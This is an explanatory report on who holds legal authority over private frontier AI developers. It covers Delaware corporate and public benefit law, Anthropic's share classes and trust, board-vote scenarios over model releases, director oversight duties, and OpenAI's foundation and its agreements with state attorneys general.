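# Who Has Legal Authority over Private Developers of Powerful AI, and What Happens When Ownership Changes

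## Authority, responsibility and ownership: the basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. "Private" here means that no government owns them, although some are publicly traded, including Anthropic since 19 November 2026. Governments treat their newest models as sensitive because they are dual-use technology, which has civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or to cause other serious harm. For example, a model that can find and repair software flaws can usually exploit them too.

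The rules on who may tell a private developer of powerful AI what to do come mostly from ordinary company law and partly from public law. Nearly all of the terms they use are older than AI.

### Three questions

Someone who asks "who is responsible for this model?" may be asking about legal authority, accountability or liability. Legal authority is a power, given by law, charter or contract, to issue an order that the recipient must obey. (A charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with a state.) Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to a particular body that can judge them and impose consequences. Liability concerns who pays, or goes to prison, if the model does harm.

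Authority, responsibility and ownership are often separate. A chief executive who publishes an essay on safety has explained himself to the public, but this does not make him accountable to anyone, because his readers cannot dismiss or fine him. A small shareholder can lose her savings through a decision she had no power to make or prevent.

### The chain of command inside a company

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules are the most relevant here. The central rule is section 141 of the state's corporation law, and every other state has an equivalent, according to OpenCasebook, an online law textbook. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, unless the charter gives that job to someone else. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority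 of the voting shares can normally remove them with or without cause. The board appoints and dismisses the senior executives, and the executives direct the staff.

Orders must pass down this chain one level at a time. If a shareholder with 60% of the votes tells an engineer to stop a training run, the engineer does not have to obey. The shareholder can replace the board, the board can instruct or replace the chief executive, and the chief executive can instruct the engineer. A single director has no more power over the engineer than the shareholder does, because a board acts by majority vote at a meeting where enough members are present, or by unanimous written consent. However, the board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, even one with a single director, and a company can create a safety committee with real power this way.

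The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. A board that approves a model based on its staff's tests is therefore usually protected in court, even if the tests were wrong.

Legal authority does not guarantee that an order will last. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode is weak evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. It does show that people with no legal authority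 to reverse a valid order can still undo it if the company cannot run without them.

### Owning shares and holding control

Control is the power to decide what a company does, usually by choosing its directors. In the simplest kind of company, every share carries one vote, so whoever owns most of the shares has control.

In Delaware, a company's charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. The charter may also give some directors more votes than others. For example, a company might have seven directors, 100 million ordinary shares, and one special share whose holder elects four of the directors. A buyer of all the ordinary shares would be entitled to practically all of the profit but would elect only three directors, and the other four could outvote them whenever they agreed.

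The two best-known frontier developers separate ownership from control. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, but a trust can appoint most of the board.

A majority owner may also have to wait for control. If the charter or bylaws divide the board into three groups, with one group up for election each year, shareholders can by default remove directors only for cause. A new majority owner may then have to win two annual elections to gain a majority of the board.

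The Delaware Code's rules on conflicts of interest recognise three kinds of controlling stockholder. The first has a majority of the votes in the election of directors. The second has the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose who fills a majority of the board seats. The third has at least one third of the votes and managerial authority over the business, if the two together give the same power as a majority of the votes. A founder who runs the company with 35% of the votes may well meet this third test. A founder who runs it with 20% is not a controlling stockholder, even if the staff readily follow his instructions, unless he has a right to fill a majority of the board seats. Other bodies of law define control differently, so the same person can have control for one purpose but not for another.

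### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a director's or trustee's enforceable duty of loyalty and care to the company, charity or purpose served. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, says loyalty forbids company directors from self-dealing or breaking the law for profit, and obliges them to make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for complying with applicable regulations. It says care requires them to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide.

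Courts enforce the duty of care leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. The usual threshold for a breach of care is gross negligence, and even then a charter may free directors from paying damages, though it cannot do so for disloyalty. The company may also pay their legal costs. These rules are meant to encourage risk-taking and were designed with shareholders' money in mind. As a result, directors of a frontier developer who honestly but carelessly approve a dangerous release will seldom have to pay shareholders damages personally.

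Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' profit, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Neither the people affected nor the public can enforce this duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing therefore lowers the required holding from $20 billion to $2 million. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it has to publish the report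 only if its charter or bylaws require it.

The form therefore lets directors weigh safety against profit but gives no one outside the company a way to make them do so. A July 2026 case made clearer how much this permission matters in a change of control, meaning a transaction that gives a different person or body the power to decide the company's conduct. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) sets out the facts. MPower Financing, a PBC, was running short of cash and was about to breach the terms of its loans. Two of its lenders offered new financing that would raise their joint holding of the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors looked for better offers, then accepted the lenders' offer. Other shareholders sued, arguing that directors who sell control must get the best price reasonably available,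 a rule lawyers call *Revlon*, after a 1986 case.

The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that the *Revlon* duty does not apply because it conflicts with a PBC director's duty to balance. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, interprets the ruling to mean that PBC directors "can and must" weigh the other interests. In practice, the permission is stronger than the obligation, because a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. The plaintiffs in this case never challenged how the committee had weighed the public benefit, and the court left open whether it might review a PBC's sale more strictly in some future case. A PBC's board may therefore reject the highest bidder on safety grounds, but a decision to accept that bid would probably also survive a legal challenge. The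 MPower case also shows that control of a company can pass through a rescue loan, with no buyer and no announced sale.

### A board that wants to wait

Suppose a Delaware company called Larkfield has seven directors, and its chief executive plans to release a new model on Friday. On Tuesday, four of the directors vote to delay the release for six more weeks of testing.

The board has legal authority. Until Tuesday the staff were right to prepare the release, because the board had left such decisions to the chief executive, but the vote overrides him. If he goes ahead with the release anyway, the board can dismiss him.

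The chief executive is accountable to the directors, and the directors are accountable to whoever can remove them. At Larkfield, that is a retired founder who holds 55% of the votes and thinks the tests are a waste of time. She cannot order the release herself, but she can elect directors who will.

Other people again bear the cost of a mistake. If the delay loses Larkfield its largest customer, all the shareholders bear the loss, including the 45% who had no say, while the business judgment rule shields the four directors. If the chief executive defies the vote and thieves use the model to empty bank accounts, the account holders or their banks bear the loss first. They may recover something from Larkfield if a court finds it liable, and Larkfield may sue its chief executive, who is unlikely to have enough money to cover much of the loss.

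If the founder is also the chief executive, the board can still dismiss her as chief executive, and she can dismiss the board. Their legal authority is unchanged, but few directors would expect a vote to dismiss her to last long.

### Outside bodies and the sources of their power

Nobody outside Larkfield has given it an order so far. Several kinds of outside body could, and their powers differ in what happens if the company refuses. A statutory power binds the company whether or not it agreed, and refusal can bring a fine, a court order or a prosecution. A charter power, such as a trust's right to elect directors, binds the company's governing bodies until someone validly amends the charter. A contract binds only those who signed it, on the terms they signed. If the company breaks a voluntary promise, people who relied on it can usually only complain.

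| Outside body | Source of its power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Constitutions, statute and judge-made law; they also enforce charters and contracts | Someone with the right to sue must bring a case |
| State attorneys general | Statute and judge-made law, especially on charities and consumer protection; contract, where a company has signed an agreement with them | The reach of their own state's law |
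| Statutory regulators | Statute | Only the powers that the legislature wrote down |
| Federal executive | Mostly statute, often one written for another purpose; contract, where the government is a customer | It must find a law that fits |
| Foreign governments | Their own statutes | The company's business, staff or assets within their reach |
| Lenders, suppliers and customers | Contract | The agreed terms, and the partner's willingness to enforce them |

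The federal executive, acting through the Commerce Department, used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign hands. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The order was binding, but Congress had not written the underlying law with AI models in mind. The Justice Department's new AI task force works in a similar way. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement and advises on new laws, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

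Voluntary promises are easy to mistake for orders when a government announces them. In September 2026 the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers signed an accord with President Trump on safety controls. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House had "set a December 31 deadline" for developers to hire external safety auditors, which sounds like a command. In the White House's own words, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "agreed" to hire the auditors and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The accord is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by missing either date. It could still get into trouble if its public statements had misled customers, because the Federal Trade Commission has statutory power over deceptive business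 practices.

### No federal licence

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal licensing statute for frontier AI, meaning a law that forbids an activity until an agency permits it. An American developer may therefore train and release a model unless some other law prevents it, and the government must find that law and use it in time. State laws do not add a licensing requirement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

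Of the many proposals in Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a licence, because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, developers are already seeking a kind of permission that no statute requires, and a later administration could drop the practice, or a developer could refuse to follow it, without any change in the law. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further by requiring every AI company to obtain a federal charter, renewable every ten years, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that this is a framework and not yet a bill.

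Other proposals would create a power to stop a model. Unlike a licence, this would let the developer proceed until an official objects. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the summary in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors was still reworking it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November.

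Democrats, who are keener on AI regulation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the president has resisted anything that might slow the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

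## How share classes and trusts decide who controls a developer

American developers don't need a federal licence to release a model, so the decision is up to the company, and ultimately to whoever chooses its directors. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors and the seven founders normally choose the rest. Members of the public have been able to buy Anthropic's shares since November 2026, but they don't choose any directors.

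Anthropic's founders were given their power late in the drafting of its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the prospectus's seven drafts. In the first draft, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose a majority of the board and the founders had no special share. A later draft gave the founders a special share that outvotes all the other shareholders on most questions.

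### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the published version, dates from 26 October and describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "general matters" are questions put to shareholders as a whole, such as a merger or the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
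| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The main powers had not changed when trading began on 19 November, after an amended filing earlier that month. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

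Founder LLC casts its 50.1% as a single block. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct it, because a majority of its members decides how it votes. The block does not shrink when the company issues more stock or when founders give shares away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say. The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each will hold 3.2% of Class A after the offering, which is 1.6% of all votes. If the seven vote together, they will have about 61% of the general vote, including the block.

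If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their 50.1% of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. If Class A holders split 60 to 40, the 50.1% does too, and the public shareholders' preference normally prevails. Outside shareholders have almost no other way to decide anything, and even then the founders' own shares make up about 22% of the Class A vote. Investors still paid $81.3 billion for stock in the offering.

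### Who the trustees are and who picks them

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Because it lacks the beneficiaries who could sue a careless trustee of an ordinary trust, someone else must have the right to enforce it, normally specified in the trust agreement. Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

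In late October, four of the five trustee seats were occupied. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company.

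In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' careers support this view. The trustees are used to weighing expert advice, but in a dispute over what a model can do, they would depend heavily on the company's staff or outside evaluators to tell them who was right.

### How the arrangement could change or lapse

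Under the charter in force before the IPO, the trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other share classes agreed. However, the trust rests on a separate agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Anthropic's 2023 design allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, and loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the separate agreement. The charter also referred to a voting agreement that might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

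Anthropic's employees now have a say through their Class E shares, which vote on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, whom the board supervises, to overrule the trust if the employees join them. He adds that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's employees had no votes when they helped to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees would have some.

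The founders' share has no fixed expiry date, but it disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The group can therefore shrink to three without losing its power. With five members left, three people would direct 50.1% of the general vote, and with three left, two would.

Once the founders' share goes, the employees' Class E shares go too, and the Class A holders would decide general matters. They would still not control the board, because the trust's share does not expire. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. It also says that if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but the new holder would choose most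 of the people who interpret them.

### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic's testers advise against releasing a new model, the chief executive wants to release it, and a director moves to delay it. If the trust's four directors support the motion and the other three oppose it, the motion passes and the release is delayed. The founders' 50.1% does not help the chief executive, because it does not let them remove any of the four. He would have to persuade one of the four to change their vote or seek the employees' help against the trust.

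If one of the trust's directors sides with the chief executive, the motion fails by 3 to 4. The trust could then remove that director and elect someone who takes testing more seriously, but customers may already be using the model by the time the new director attends a meeting.

A vacancy further weakens the trust's position. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That leaves six directors, three of them the trust's, so a vote can tie. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails. The pre-IPO charter instead let the chief executive break the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. It is unclear whether the IPO charter kept this rule. The table shows the result under both rules, assuming the chief executive favours release.

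| Motion before the board | Tie with no tie-break | Tie that the chief executive breaks |
|---|---|---|
| To stop a release that executives may otherwise make | Fails, and the model goes out | Fails, and the model goes out |
| To approve a release that needs the board's consent | Fails, and the model stays back | Passes, and the model goes out |

The tie-break therefore matters only if a release needs the board's consent, which the prospectus leaves unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions, and Popular AI's account of the chain of command leaves deployment to executives and staff under the board's supervision. If that is right, a 3 to 3 vote would not stop a release, whatever the charter says about ties. The trust can prevent a tie by filling its empty board seat. In October, though, the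 trust had only four trustees, one short, and they could split evenly over whom to appoint.

### Why the trust has no veto

The trustees cannot veto a release. The prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to Popular AI. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss the chief executive either, so they must find directors who will.

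Directors elected by the trust owe their duties to the company, not to the trust, and must decide for themselves how to weigh safety against profit. If a director voted for a delay only because a trustee told her to, she would not be exercising her own judgment, and a court could hold that against her.

The trustees also need to know about a decision in time to influence it. The pre-IPO charter required Anthropic to notify them before certain major steps, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares, neither of which covers an ordinary product launch. If the trustees learn about a disputed release after it has happened, they can only choose different directors to decide on the next one.

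Still, the power to replace a majority of the board gives the trustees considerable influence over time. A chief executive who knows that they can install four new directors has reason to listen to them, especially if he expects several disputes. The power is weakest against a single quick decision, and the decision to release a model can be one.

### Suing over the public benefit

If the board makes a bad decision and the trustees do nothing, shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Now that Anthropic is listed, section 367 of Delaware's corporation law allows such a suit by shareholders with at least $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. The trust probably cannot meet that threshold, since it owns one unlisted share with no right to profits. It can replace directors who neglect the mission, but it would need an ally with ordinary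 stock to sue them.

The plaintiffs would then face the lenient test in section 365, which an informed and disinterested decision nearly always passes. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director who fails the test but had no conflict of interest is not considered to have acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of damages and legal costs. The charter may therefore spare her from paying damages. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, which matters at Anthropic because two founders sit on the board and each founder's holding was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price.

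Because only shareholders can sue, the typical complaint will probably be that the board was too cautious and lost them money. But a campaign group or a worried rich person could buy the $2 million of shares needed to sue and argue that a release neglected the public. Such a case would be difficult to win for the reasons above, and CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that there are very few precedents to guide it.

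### The duty to watch for disaster

Delaware law also requires directors of every company to watch for serious trouble. This duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had illegally paid doctors to refer patients. In 1996 the Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted a test under which directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and knowingly fail to monitor it or to act on serious warnings.

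Either failure counts as disloyalty, so a charter cannot excuse the directors from damages. The $2 million threshold does not apply either. Anyone who held even one share when the wrong occurred can sue on the company's behalf, but she must usually persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. She must also show bad faith. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

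Such claims nearly always failed in the two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections, but according to the complaint, its board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule that managers must report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

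In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. After the court refused to dismiss the main claim, the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

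### Would ignored safety warnings be enough?

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own prospectus, so the company could hardly deny that the safety of its models is mission critical. Its directors' liability for ignoring a warning would depend on how they ignored it.

Suppose testers report that a new model can take over hospital computer systems, the company releases it anyway, and criminals use it to attack hospitals that way. If the directors never saw the report because nobody had arranged for them to receive such reports, the case would resemble Blue Bell's. Shareholders would struggle to allege that Anthropic had made no such arrangement, because its board has a safety and risk committee. In October the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

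If an executive kept the report from the committee, the claim would be against the executive, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that senior officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Directors would be at greater risk of liability if the minutes showed that they had received the report and asked nothing, because a court might well infer that they had knowingly disregarded a serious warning.

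The directors would be safest if they had questioned the testers, heard the managers' reply and approved the release because they thought the risk was small. They would almost certainly win, however many hospitals suffered, because under *Caremark* directors are liable for failing to pay attention but not for honest misjudgments.

A plaintiff also has a stronger case if the company broke a law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. The plaintiffs alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, but they could not identify a law the company had broken or show that the directors had acted in bad faith. Until recently, plaintiffs suing directors over the release of a dangerous model would usually have faced the same difficulty. California's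 SB 53 reduces it by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Directors who knowingly let such a company ignore its framework would be letting it break the law, which is much closer to what happened at Caremark.

None of this is likely to stop a release. The suit normally follows the disaster, and any damages go to the company, not the hospitals. The threat of a suit gives directors a good reason to set up a committee, read its reports and keep careful minutes, but much less reason to decide in favour of caution once they have done so.

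### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Founders have more power at three of Anthropic's large rivals, including Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta and Alphabet each have a class of stock with ten votes per share, and their founders own most of it. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes.

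Neither Meta nor Alphabet is a public benefit corporation, and neither has a trust that elects directors. If Meta's board voted to delay a model against Zuckerberg's wishes, he could replace the whole board. To do the same at Alphabet, Page or Brin would need the support of the other or of other shareholders. Anthropic's founders could replace only three of its seven directors.

Founders also work to keep such control. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders one new non-voting share for each share they held, which would let Zuckerberg sell or donate stock while keeping his votes. A shareholder challenged the plan in the Court of Chancery within a week. Legal 500's columnist expects Meta to do better than the founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, whose attempt to add special control seven years after listing led to a case in the same court. Meta's charter already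 gave Zuckerberg his votes. Anthropic's founders avoided the problem by creating their share before the public could buy any stock.

xAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, has a shorter chain of command. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the way SpaceX's IPO concentrated power in him with Anthropic's group of seven. An xAI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can appeal to her manager and then to Musk, who is both chief executive and controlling shareholder.

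Shareholders may also find it harder to sue because SpaceX is a Texas company. Texas lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf, whereas one share is enough in Delaware. At SpaceX's offer-price value of about $1.77 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth about $53 billion.

### For and against insulating the board

The main argument for these structures is that an ordinary board finds it hard to give up profit for safety, because investors might dismiss the directors over a costly delay. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, and its structure prevents them from voting the directors out for doing so. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment (Hindustan Times,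 *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He also said that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. These promises would be hard to keep if shareholders could remove him.

Insulation need not hurt investors either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures don't measure safety, and founder control may not have caused the difference, since founders of unusually promising companies are in the best position to demand control.

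The objection to protecting a developer's leaders from investors is that they may then not be accountable to anyone. Meta resisted for years when shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. In that case the investors wanted more caution, and the insulated founder was an obstacle. Anthropic's founders may be more careful, but the company's structure does not guarantee it. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

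The objection is stronger against Meta than against Anthropic. A majority of Anthropic's board can remove Amodei, and trustees with no financial stake in the company choose that majority. It is less clear to whom the trustees are accountable. They elect one another, they have no beneficiaries, and the people best placed to overrule them are the founders and employees whose work they are meant to oversee. A member of the public who thinks the trustees have failed has no vote and, unless she buys stock, no right to sue the directors.

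Anthropic's suppliers cannot outvote its trustees, but its board still has to pay them even if it holds back a profitable model. When the company listed, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and other infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within a year, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

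## OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general who supervise it

OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, also has a separate body that chooses its directors, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general supervise it. In October 2025, two of them used their position to ensure that a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

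### Why a charity answers to the state

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries may be too numerous or too hard to identify to sue it themselves. American law therefore makes the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, responsible for holding charities to account in court. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

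Two states have authority over the Foundation because its founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 but ran it from San Francisco. California's charity statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A California court had taken a similar view in *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012). Critics cited that case in their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which asked the state to intervene.

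An attorney general supervises a charity's assets and its purpose. If donors give money for a children's hospital, the directors cannot spend it on a golf course, even if they all agree. OpenAI's charity held an unusual asset, control of a leading AI developer. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Directors who gave up control for too little in return, or gave it to people with no duty to the mission, would have risked a lawsuit from either state.

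### How two states changed the restructuring

The charity created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, kept the right to manage it and capped investors' profits. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that its structure had evolved as it faced intense competition from for-profit companies.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business while the charity concentrated on work in fields such as health care, education and science. The charity would have become a minority shareholder. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, says the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of OpenAI's operations, because their power over the business came from the charity's control of it.

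Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control. Both officials negotiated the details for months before the restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025.

The two attorneys general obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI in exchange for a promise not to object to its new structure, without having to win a case. The promise was valuable to OpenAI because it wanted a structure that would attract investors, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it for a long time.

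The charity still gave up its direct management of the business, its right to all profits above the cap, and its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. In return it received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares. Not For Private Gain considers the result contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

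### What the California memorandum requires

The memorandum of 27 October 2025 is a signed agreement between Bonta and the Foundation. Its first important provision concerns OpenAI Group's Class N shares, which give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

The Foundation can also remove directors, but it shares this power. Not For Private Gain found that other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the other votes. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

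The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or its main assets, change its mission, or issue most kinds of new stock that carry a vote in director elections. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can give them up.

The second provision replaces the directors' usual duty to balance competing interests when they decide questions of safety and security. OpenAI's charter requires them to decide these questions by the mission alone and ignore every other interest, including shareholders' financial interest. An OpenAI director who believes that a six-week safety delay serves the mission must therefore vote for it, even if it would cost investors so much that an Anthropic director could reasonably reject it.

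The rule removes profit from the decision but does not require caution, because a director may sincerely believe that an early release benefits humanity. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The third provision concerns the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. The SSC reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own limits. The Foundation must tell Bonta in advance about any material change to these powers.

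The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend every meeting of its board and committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly receive, and anything else they get on safety and security. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring.

The remaining provisions help Bonta check on OpenAI. Members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and the company's senior executives must be available every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, including a change of control. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets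 no fines, so if OpenAI broke it, Bonta would probably ask the court to order compliance.

### Delaware's statement

In Delaware, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on condition that OpenAI accept a list of commitments. The main ones match California's, including the Foundation's power over directors, the mission-only rule and the SSC's power to halt a release. Only California, however, requires OpenAI to give notice before moving its headquarters out of the state.

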